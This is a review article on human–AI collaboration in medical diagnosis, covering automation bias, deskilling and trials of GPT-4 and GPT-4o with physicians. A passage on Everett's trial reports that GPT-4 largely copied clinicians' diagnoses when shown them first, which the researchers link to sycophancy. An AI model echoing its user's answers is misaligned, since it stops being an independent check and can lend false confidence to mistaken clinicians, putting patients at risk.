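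When people saw the AI's probability for each of the seven categories, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Two other outputs from the same program did not help. One was a single probability that the lesion was malignant, which doesn't identify its category. The other was a set of similar images with known diagnoses, which people took much longer to use and increasingly ignored.

The least experienced participants gained the most, although the relationship between experience and gain was weak. The most experienced group, only 15 people with more than ten years' experience, gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure of their first answer. They gained nothing when they were confident, because they were usually right in those cases and had little to gain.

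The 77.0% is augmentation, but probably not synergy. Participants saw equal numbers of images from each category, and the AI's average accuracy across the categories was 77.7%. The paper's claim that people and AI together beat either alone depends on its results for groups. On 600 images, Tschandl and colleagues compared single people, simulated groups, the AI, and groups combined with the AI:

| Who gave the answer | Accuracy |
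| --- | --- |
| One person | 64.8% |
| Group of people | 73.7% |
| AI alone | 76.9% |
| Group of people and AI | 81.0% |

The researchers combined the group's ratings with the AI's probabilities after the fact, so nobody in the group had to decide how far to trust the AI. With seven categories, people who are wrong can also choose different wrong answers. If four of ten people correctly choose melanoma and the other six are spread across the remaining categories, melanoma wins with less than half of the votes. In a yes-or-no question like the prostate task, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half of the votes to win.

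### Pooling physicians and language models

This advantage should be even larger when the possible answers are not limited to a fixed list. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases and the physicians' 40,762 answers came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on such cases. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

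Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned 1 point for ranking first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, weighted by how accurate that list's source had been on other cases. Suppose one physician lists appendicitis and then Crohn's disease, another lists a kidney stone and then Crohn's disease, and a model ranks Crohn's disease first. With equal weights, Crohn's disease wins with 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 points, although neither physician ranked it first.

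Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Even so, combining a model's list with one physician's list was more accurate than using the model alone, and adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician had listed it in about a third of those. When two models were both wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. A second model is therefore less useful than you would expect from its accuracy, because it repeats more of the first model's mistakes than a physician does.

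Those models are now old, and physicians added least to the best of them, so they would probably add less to a current one. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a press release from the lead author's employer, the Max Planck Society, says the benefit holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions. That fits the modest result for prostate scans.

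### The cost in people and time

Tschandl and colleagues note that the main drawback of groups is that "raters cannot be cloned". On the 50 shared prostate cases, radiologists typically took 123 seconds per scan unaided, 145 seconds when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 116 seconds when they saw the AI's first. At 145 seconds each, eight radiologists spend a combined total of about 19 minutes on one scan. Reading all 75 scans would take roughly 24 hours of their combined time and yield three more right answers than the AI gave alone.

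The physicians don't have to meet to pool their opinions. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), an earlier study of pooled diagnoses without AI, points out that software can combine opinions with little coordination, unlike the case conferences that hospitals already hold. But the patient still has to wait until the slowest physician finishes.

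Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for another expert only when the first one disagrees with the models or is unsure. For a yes-or-no question, sending only the disagreements to a second radiologist gives the same answers as a three-way vote between the AI and two radiologists, because a third vote cannot change the result once two agree. In the first phase of the prostate experiment, radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 30% of readings, so this method would have needed an average of 1.3 radiologists per scan instead of 2. The second radiologist would have to read the scan without seeing the earlier answers, since knowing them could make the errors more alike. Chen and colleagues did not test this method, so it is unknown how much of the eight-person vote's benefit it would keep.

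## How wrong AI advice changes doctors' answers

In the prostate experiment, radiologists seldom gave up a right answer because the AI's answer was different. But a real program makes few errors, and many of them fall on cases that doctors would also get wrong, so the effect of the bad advice itself is hard to isolate. Several research teams have therefore planted errors in the advice, which lets them choose how often it is wrong and on which cases.

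### Experience gives partial protection

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI program. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

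| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

If these percentages hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced about 71%. Either group would have rated 70% correctly by copying every AI suggestion.

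The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the size of the gap doesn't prove that the wrong suggestions caused it. The prostate radiologists were also far less accurate when the AI was wrong, mostly because they had made the same mistakes before seeing its answer. The direction of the errors is better evidence of automation bias. When the suggested rating in the mammogram study was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it most, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' index of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

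*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on experts, but the marks had less effect on more experienced readers, as in Dratsch's study.

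When AI wrongly reassures radiologists, it may mislead them partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they looked at those cases less. Even an experienced radiologist cannot disagree with the AI about a tumour they never look at.

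### Keeping the AI's result on record

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw "normal" or "abnormal" on each image, a result the researchers had written but attributed to a different AI program each time. The results were identical in all three sessions and wrong for 12 patients, 4 with cancer and 8 without.

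The instructions changed between sessions. In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session, they were again told it would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled abnormal. The table covers only the 12 patients for whom the AI was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
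| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| AI result kept | 33.0 | 86.0 |
| AI result deleted | 26.7 | 80.5 |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7 | 80.5 |

Here the same radiologists read the same images without AI, so the comparison is much cleaner than Dratsch's. They almost always found these four cancers unaided, but missed them between a fifth and a third of the time when the AI's result was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with CAD that had a similar result. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

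The effect of keeping or deleting the result is much less certain. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed it would be deleted, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But the analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth had guessed that the experiment was about their behaviour. With eight X-rays each, the five made 40 readings, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. The difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance.

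Bernstein and colleagues think, plausibly, that a doctor who might be sued is safer agreeing with the AI if its result is on file. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch gives the common advice to make users feel accountable for their own decisions as one way to reduce automation bias. But accountability might increase that bias if people expect trouble only when they overrule the AI and are wrong.

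The boxes seemed to help radiologists find cancers that the AI had labelled normal, which is surprising because those cancers had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays and left more attention for the rest. However, the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 90 images three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

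### Explanations and training

If doctors could see why an AI reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part, and a randomly chosen half received explanations. Each explanation was a heat map of the chest X-ray showing which areas the AI had relied on, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study.

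The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they read two vignettes without AI, then six with it, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

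Unaided clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that chance could explain. The explanations were heat maps, which show what parts of an image influenced the model's conclusion but not whether the conclusion was right, so perhaps they could not have helped much. A different kind of explanation might help more.

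Training in the use of AI is another possible safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

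Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages include the three vignettes whose recommendations were the same in both groups. If physicians did equally well on those, the errors must have lowered scores by about 28 points on each vignette that contained one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never saw the bad advice. The effect was presumably larger among those who did.

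The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether physicians with the flawed set did worse than they would have done without AI. The sample was small, and the trial seems to have lost participants, since *Trust or Verify?*, the registered protocol, lists 50.

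### From susceptibility to net harm

These experiments measure susceptibility, meaning how far a wrong output pulls doctors away from the right answer. The net effect of a program also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. If it raises accuracy by *g* points on cases where its advice is sound and lowers it by *l* points where the advice is misleading, and a share *m* of cases is misleading, then:

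average change = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*

In Jabbour's study, *g* was 2.9 and *l* was 11.3 for clinicians who saw no explanations. The average change is zero when *m* is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 judgements. Unaided clinicians would get 730 of them right.

| Share of cases with the biased model | Right answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 688 |
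| 20% | 731 |
| 5% | 752 |
| 1% | 758 |

A hospital whose model misled clinicians in 1 case in 20 would therefore still make more correct diagnoses than a hospital without AI. However, a systematically biased model repeatedly errs on the same kinds of patient, and those patients would be better off without it even though average accuracy improves.

Most of the studies planted errors far more often than a usable program would make them. The advice was wrong or biased in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's study, half of the AI cases in Jabbour's, and half of the vignettes given to the flawed-advice group in Qazi's. Bernstein's rate of 13% was more realistic. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review in which AI had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% on chest X-rays, which means errors in roughly one case in eight or nine.

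Planted errors can also be more obvious than real ones. Unaided radiologists missed hardly any of the four cancers in Bernstein's study, so nearly every miss with AI was a loss, meaning a cancer they would have found alone. Real programs tend to miss cancers that are harder to see. If unaided doctors would find only half of these, wrong reassurance from AI can make them miss at most that half, and *l* will be smaller.

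Doctors do sometimes reject real AI errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a fracture program with seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven disagreed with the program, and they were right in 76. This result is encouraging, but the count excludes errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

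On the other hand, each error could be more dangerous when errors are rare. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth mammogram may become suspicious, while one who sees a single error in 200 cases has little reason to stay alert. The planted-error experiments lasted for dozens of cases at most, so they can't measure how months of mostly correct advice affect vigilance. Their results are consistent with the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists underused good advice on average, because someone can give a program too little weight overall and still follow some of its errors.

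### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Months of work with AI might also make doctors worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

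In late 2021, the clinics adopted a program that marks possible growths on the live video. They were taking part in a randomised trial, so they used the program on some days and not on others. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare examinations done without AI in the three months before adoption with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after adoption, when doctors were still getting used to the program.

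| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adoption | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After adoption | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After adoption | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The patients in the second period included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference would tend to raise the rate. They were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower it, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

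The fall may still have had other causes. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways that the records don't capture, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients examined without AI. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because inspection time could affect detection considerably.

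The last row of the table adds to the doubt. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, they should have done better with the program on than they had before adopting it. They seem to have done slightly worse, although this could be due to chance. A change in patients or hurried examinations would lower the detection rate both with and without the program. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in them had already lost skill by the time they examined the comparison patients. Zhou replies that someone would have to check whether those doctors had used AI at all.

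Even if the loss was real, it may not have involved the most dangerous growths. Doctors working without AI found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was adopted as before, and they found 6 cancers before adoption and 8 after. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, had the opposite result. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. The editorial reports that detection without AI did not decline after the centre began using the program, and that doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study was also observational, and its team included developers of the software. The editorial's explanation for the difference is that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced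 doctors, but that study included no less experienced doctors.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, accept the result but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and say that only rigorous trials can establish whether the effect is real. Such a trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then compare how well they all examine patients without it.

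## Physicians given language models: three randomised trials

A language model's answer depends on what the physician types, whereas a program that reads X-rays gives every radiologist the same output for the same image. A physician using a language model therefore has to ask a useful question as well as judge the reply. Three randomised trials tested what physicians gain from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Overlapping teams ran all three, mainly at Stanford University and at hospitals affiliated with Harvard, and also scored GPT-4 alone in each. Physicians gained little or nothing from GPT-4 in one trial and clearly improved in the other two, but they did not do better than GPT-4 alone in any of the three.

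### GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

The vignettes described real patients and came from a set of 105 that researchers had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had released them publicly, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Goh's team avoided simplistic and extremely rare cases and reworded phrases that would have given the answer away.

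Participants filled in a grid for each case so that the researchers could score their reasoning as well as their final answer. Two graders marked each grid without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Three plausible diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
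| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

Twelve of the 19 points are for listing evidence and only 2 are for the right final diagnosis. Someone who names a wrong diagnosis but argues sensibly can still earn most of the points. This scoring probably favours a language model, which writes out every finding without tiring, over a physician with about ten minutes per case.

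The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of half a point on the 19-point scale. Adjusted for differences among physicians and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Physicians with GPT-4 also had somewhat higher odds of a correct final diagnosis, but chance could easily explain that. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial did not prove that GPT-4 makes no difference.

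### Who prompted GPT-4 when it worked alone

The researchers wrote the prompt for the AI-alone score themselves. They refined it over several attempts, following established advice on prompting, and used the same wording for every case. They ran it three times in separate sessions, and a physician copied in the vignettes and did not alter GPT-4's replies. The graders marked these answers together with the physicians' and did not know which were which.

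GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 2 to 30 points, so the lead could be trivial or very large. The interval is wide because three runs on six cases give only 18 answers, and the analysis treated them all as the work of a single participant. That was sensible, since repeated runs of one model tend to give similar answers.

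Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 alone outperformed even the physicians who could use it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it outperformed those who could not. The physicians with GPT-4 scored about 2 points higher than those without it, so GPT-4 alone led the physicians who had it by about 14 points. If that estimate is about as uncertain as the estimate of its lead over the physicians without it, the confidence interval would extend roughly to zero.

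The AI also received different prompts when it worked alone than when physicians consulted it. The physicians wrote their own prompts without any training, and 29 of the 50 participants used language models less than once a month. The surviving transcripts show that every physician with access did use GPT-4, but a physician who asks about a single symptom will get a less useful answer than one who enters the whole case. The assisted physicians may have scored below the AI alone because they dismissed good answers, as the radiologists in the prostate experiment did, or because they never got them. Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting was the problem, but, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not test any explanation.

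Physicians who used language models more than once a month appeared to gain 5 points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. That would fit the prompting explanation, but the true effect for the frequent users could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16.

Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for AI diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts, so GPT-4 did only the last part of the diagnostic work.

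### Decisions about treatment and testing

In the same weeks, the team began a larger trial of management, the doctors' term for deciding which tests and treatments a patient should have. For *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 92 physicians and again gave a random half of them GPT-4 alongside their usual resources.

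Management questions often have several acceptable answers. Suppose a hospital patient's scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in the upper part of a lung. The lump may well be cancer, but the right response depends on the patient. Someone who is unlikely to come back for follow-up may need a biopsy immediately, while repeated scans may be enough for someone with a short life expectancy.

The physicians had an hour for up to five cases like this. They received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers. For each case, five experts had agreed on a list of reasonable answers and the points each was worth. One case, about a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, had 23 points available. The lists were so thorough that a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a failure.

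Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% over five runs of each case, with a prompt the researchers wrote. The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 in GPT-4's.

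Some of the physicians' gain may come from how the researchers scored the answers. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a longer list could only help. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers, the gain fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment is arguably too harsh, because an answer also gets longer when the model reminds a physician of a useful test. The true benefit probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

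Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time reduced the gain only slightly, to 5.4 points. No group was prompted to reconsider without AI, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's advice and how much from thinking again.

Because the score ignored bad suggestions, one of the researchers separately rated every answer for possible harm, without knowing who had written it. About 4% of answers with GPT-4 and 3% of those without it were rated highly likely to cause harm. Just under 8% of answers in each group were rated as able to cause severe harm. This is reassuring, but it depends on one person's judgement.

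### A system that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem Goh's team had suspected in the diagnosis trial. They wrote the prompt in advance and built it into a customised version of GPT-4, so clinicians only had to paste in the vignette. The system replied with five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. It could also produce a table comparing the clinician's diagnoses with its own and criticising each one. Clinicians could then question it as they liked.

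The trial took place in December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 clinicians, almost all in internal medicine. It used the six vignettes and the 19-point score from the diagnosis trial. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five clinicians to one of two procedures. In one, 27 clinicians saw GPT-4's opinion before writing their own answers. In the other, 43 answered first and pasted their answers into the system with the vignette. They then read GPT-4's opinion and a comparison of it with their own, and kept or revised their answers.

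| Who gave the answer | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, probably rounded from the median of 89.5% in its discussion. Both assisted groups scored significantly higher than clinicians with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance.

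The researchers didn't assign anyone to work without the AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second. These clinicians knew they could revise their first answers, so they may have taken less care over them, and they had extra time to think about the case afterwards. However, physicians without GPT-4 had scored 74% on the same vignettes in the diagnosis trial, where they had no second chance, so carelessness probably did not lower the 75% by much.

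The final diagnosis and the next steps matter most to a patient. Together they are worth 4 of the 19 points but account for nearly half of the improvement clinicians made after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI's advice raised clinicians' scores on these two parts in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, or about 8% of all answers.

Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these two parts than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This is surprising because the usual worry is that people who see the machine's answer first will stop thinking independently. That may still have happened, but GPT-4's answers on these cases were nearly always good, so following them closely was a good strategy.

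The second opinion was also less independent than the researchers had intended. They had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer. To check whether it did, they compared 29 cases in which GPT-4 had received a clinician's answer with 29 in which it had seen only the vignette. GPT-4's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses for the same vignette in 48% of the cases where it had received them and 3% of the cases where it had not.

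Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. In the majority votes on prostate scans, another opinion helped only when its errors differed from those of the other voters. An AI that repeats the clinician's list is therefore a poor check on it, and its agreement may make a mistaken clinician more confident. A system could avoid this by showing the model only the vignette until it has given its own answer.

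It is unclear how much the comparison table contributed. GPT-4 failed to display it in 10% of the cases where clinicians had answered first. The table was optional for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, and they did at least as well as those who answered first. The benefit may have come mainly from giving every clinician GPT-4's answer to a well-written prompt about the whole case.

### Augmentation without synergy

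The clinicians in Everett's trial did better with the AI than without it, but both assisted groups scored slightly below the AI alone, so the trial showed augmentation without synergy. Everett and colleagues also state that the assisted clinicians did not do better than the AI alone.

They also report no significant difference between AI alone and the assisted clinicians, but this does not show that the two were equal. The AI-alone score comes from 30 answers to six cases, and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points between the two procedures. It could easily have missed a small advantage for either side.

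Poor prompting cannot explain why these clinicians failed to improve on the AI. The AI-alone score came from a random sample of 30 answers that the system had shown to clinicians who saw its opinion first. These clinicians started with answers that scored about 87% on average and submitted answers that averaged 85%. They lost at least as much as they gained from any corrections, perhaps by rejecting good suggestions or by not copying out all the evidence that GPT-4 had listed. The average scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

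The AI scored 87%, which also left few points to gain. This does not explain the management trial, where GPT-4 alone missed more than half of the available points and physicians using GPT-4 still scored no higher than it did. The physicians must have known some things that GPT-4 did not, but if that knowledge added points, they lost about as many by leaving out good suggestions. An hour was also too short for anyone to write down everything on the experts' lists.

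### Why the results differed

The table compares the three trials. Scores are medians for the diagnosis trial and averages for the other two.

| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial | Everett's trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Diagnosis | Treatment and testing | Diagnosis, same cases |
| Interface | Ordinary ChatGPT | Ordinary ChatGPT | Custom system with a built-in prompt |
| Training | None in prompting | Basic instruction | Live demonstration |
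| Without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| With GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% | 82% or 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% |

The two Goh trials may not conflict. The diagnosis trial's confidence interval includes gains of up to 8 points, so its result is compatible with the 6.5-point benefit in the management trial, as far as scores on different scales can be compared. The management trial also had nearly twice as many physicians, which made a modest benefit easier to detect.

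*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the difference, if it is real, could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model. The evidence does not support the idea that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis, although the task is the obvious candidate because a physician deciding on treatment may benefit from a list of things to consider even when the diagnosis is clear. In the management trial, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0) on questions about diagnosis, more than on questions about management decisions. The clinicians in Everett's study also improved on the same cases on which physicians in the diagnosis trial had not.

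The interface is a better explanation for the difference between the diagnosis trial and Everett's. Both trials used the same vignettes and scoring, and unaided clinicians scored almost the same in each. GPT-4 alone did no better in the later trial, so a stronger model can't have caused the improvement. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their customised system.

They may be right, but no trial randomly assigned physicians between the ordinary chatbot and the custom system. Everett's clinicians took part a year later, and 47 of the 70 (67%) used generative AI at least monthly or so, compared with 21 of the 50 (42%) in the diagnosis trial. They had also watched a live demonstration. A trial that gave similar physicians one system or the other, with the same introduction, could separate the effect of the system from the effects of these differences.

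The form of the advice made a large difference in a separate radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Physicians who saw a language model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though chance could explain either gain. A language model's raw output may therefore help much less than the same knowledge in a better format.

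None of the three trials tested the effect of training, because within each trial every physician with GPT-4 had roughly the same introduction. A later trial in Pakistan involved far more training but did not settle the question either.

### Newer models

The GPT-4 trials show how physicians used one early model, but much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI alone can do today. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Lifespan.io covered the paper in *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*.

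According to the medical reference service epocrates, o1 had a median score of 89% on management vignettes, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. The physicians' scores match the medians in Goh's management trial, so Brodeur's team seems to have compared o1 with the physicians from that trial. GPT-4 alone had averaged 43.7% on what appear to be the same cases.

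Brodeur's team also tested o1, a model from 2024, on records of real emergency patients. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. The published accounts do not show how well physicians would do with o1's help, because they compare it with physicians who did not have it. Results like these still encourage the argument that AI alone will give the best care. A report on the study by JMIR, a medical publisher, says that prospective trials still need to examine how to fit such models safely into clinical work.

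Two trials with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, do allow a three-way comparison, although both used vignettes. Qazi's team ran one of them in Pakistan, where it also ran the trial with planted errors described earlier. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the team trained 60 physicians in AI and then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, says this training also lasted 20 hours.

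Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71%, and those without it scored 43%. GPT-4o alone scored about 11.5 points higher than physicians who used it. The physicians' 28-point gain is much larger than in any of the GPT-4 trials, but training may not be the reason, since both groups had received it and the physicians without AI had a lot of room for improvement. As in the American trials, the result is augmentation without synergy.

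LUMS also reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, often when the case involved warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances. If physicians could recognise these cases in advance and otherwise follow the AI, their average would exceed the AI's. Recognising them in advance is much harder than picking them out afterwards, since in some of the 31% the physician will just have been lucky.

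The other trial is a possible case of synergy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed patients with joint or immune diseases in three vignettes. Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it, and they also did better than GPT-4o alone. They could also use their usual sources, which may have helped them spot its mistakes. But with only three vignettes, the AI-alone score depends heavily on the choice of cases. It would be odd if students could improve on a model when trained physicians could not, so the result needs repeating with many more cases.

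### Simulated consultations and rare diseases

Vignettes leave out the work of getting information from a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

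After adjustment, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among up to three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not look anything up when they worked without the assistant, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

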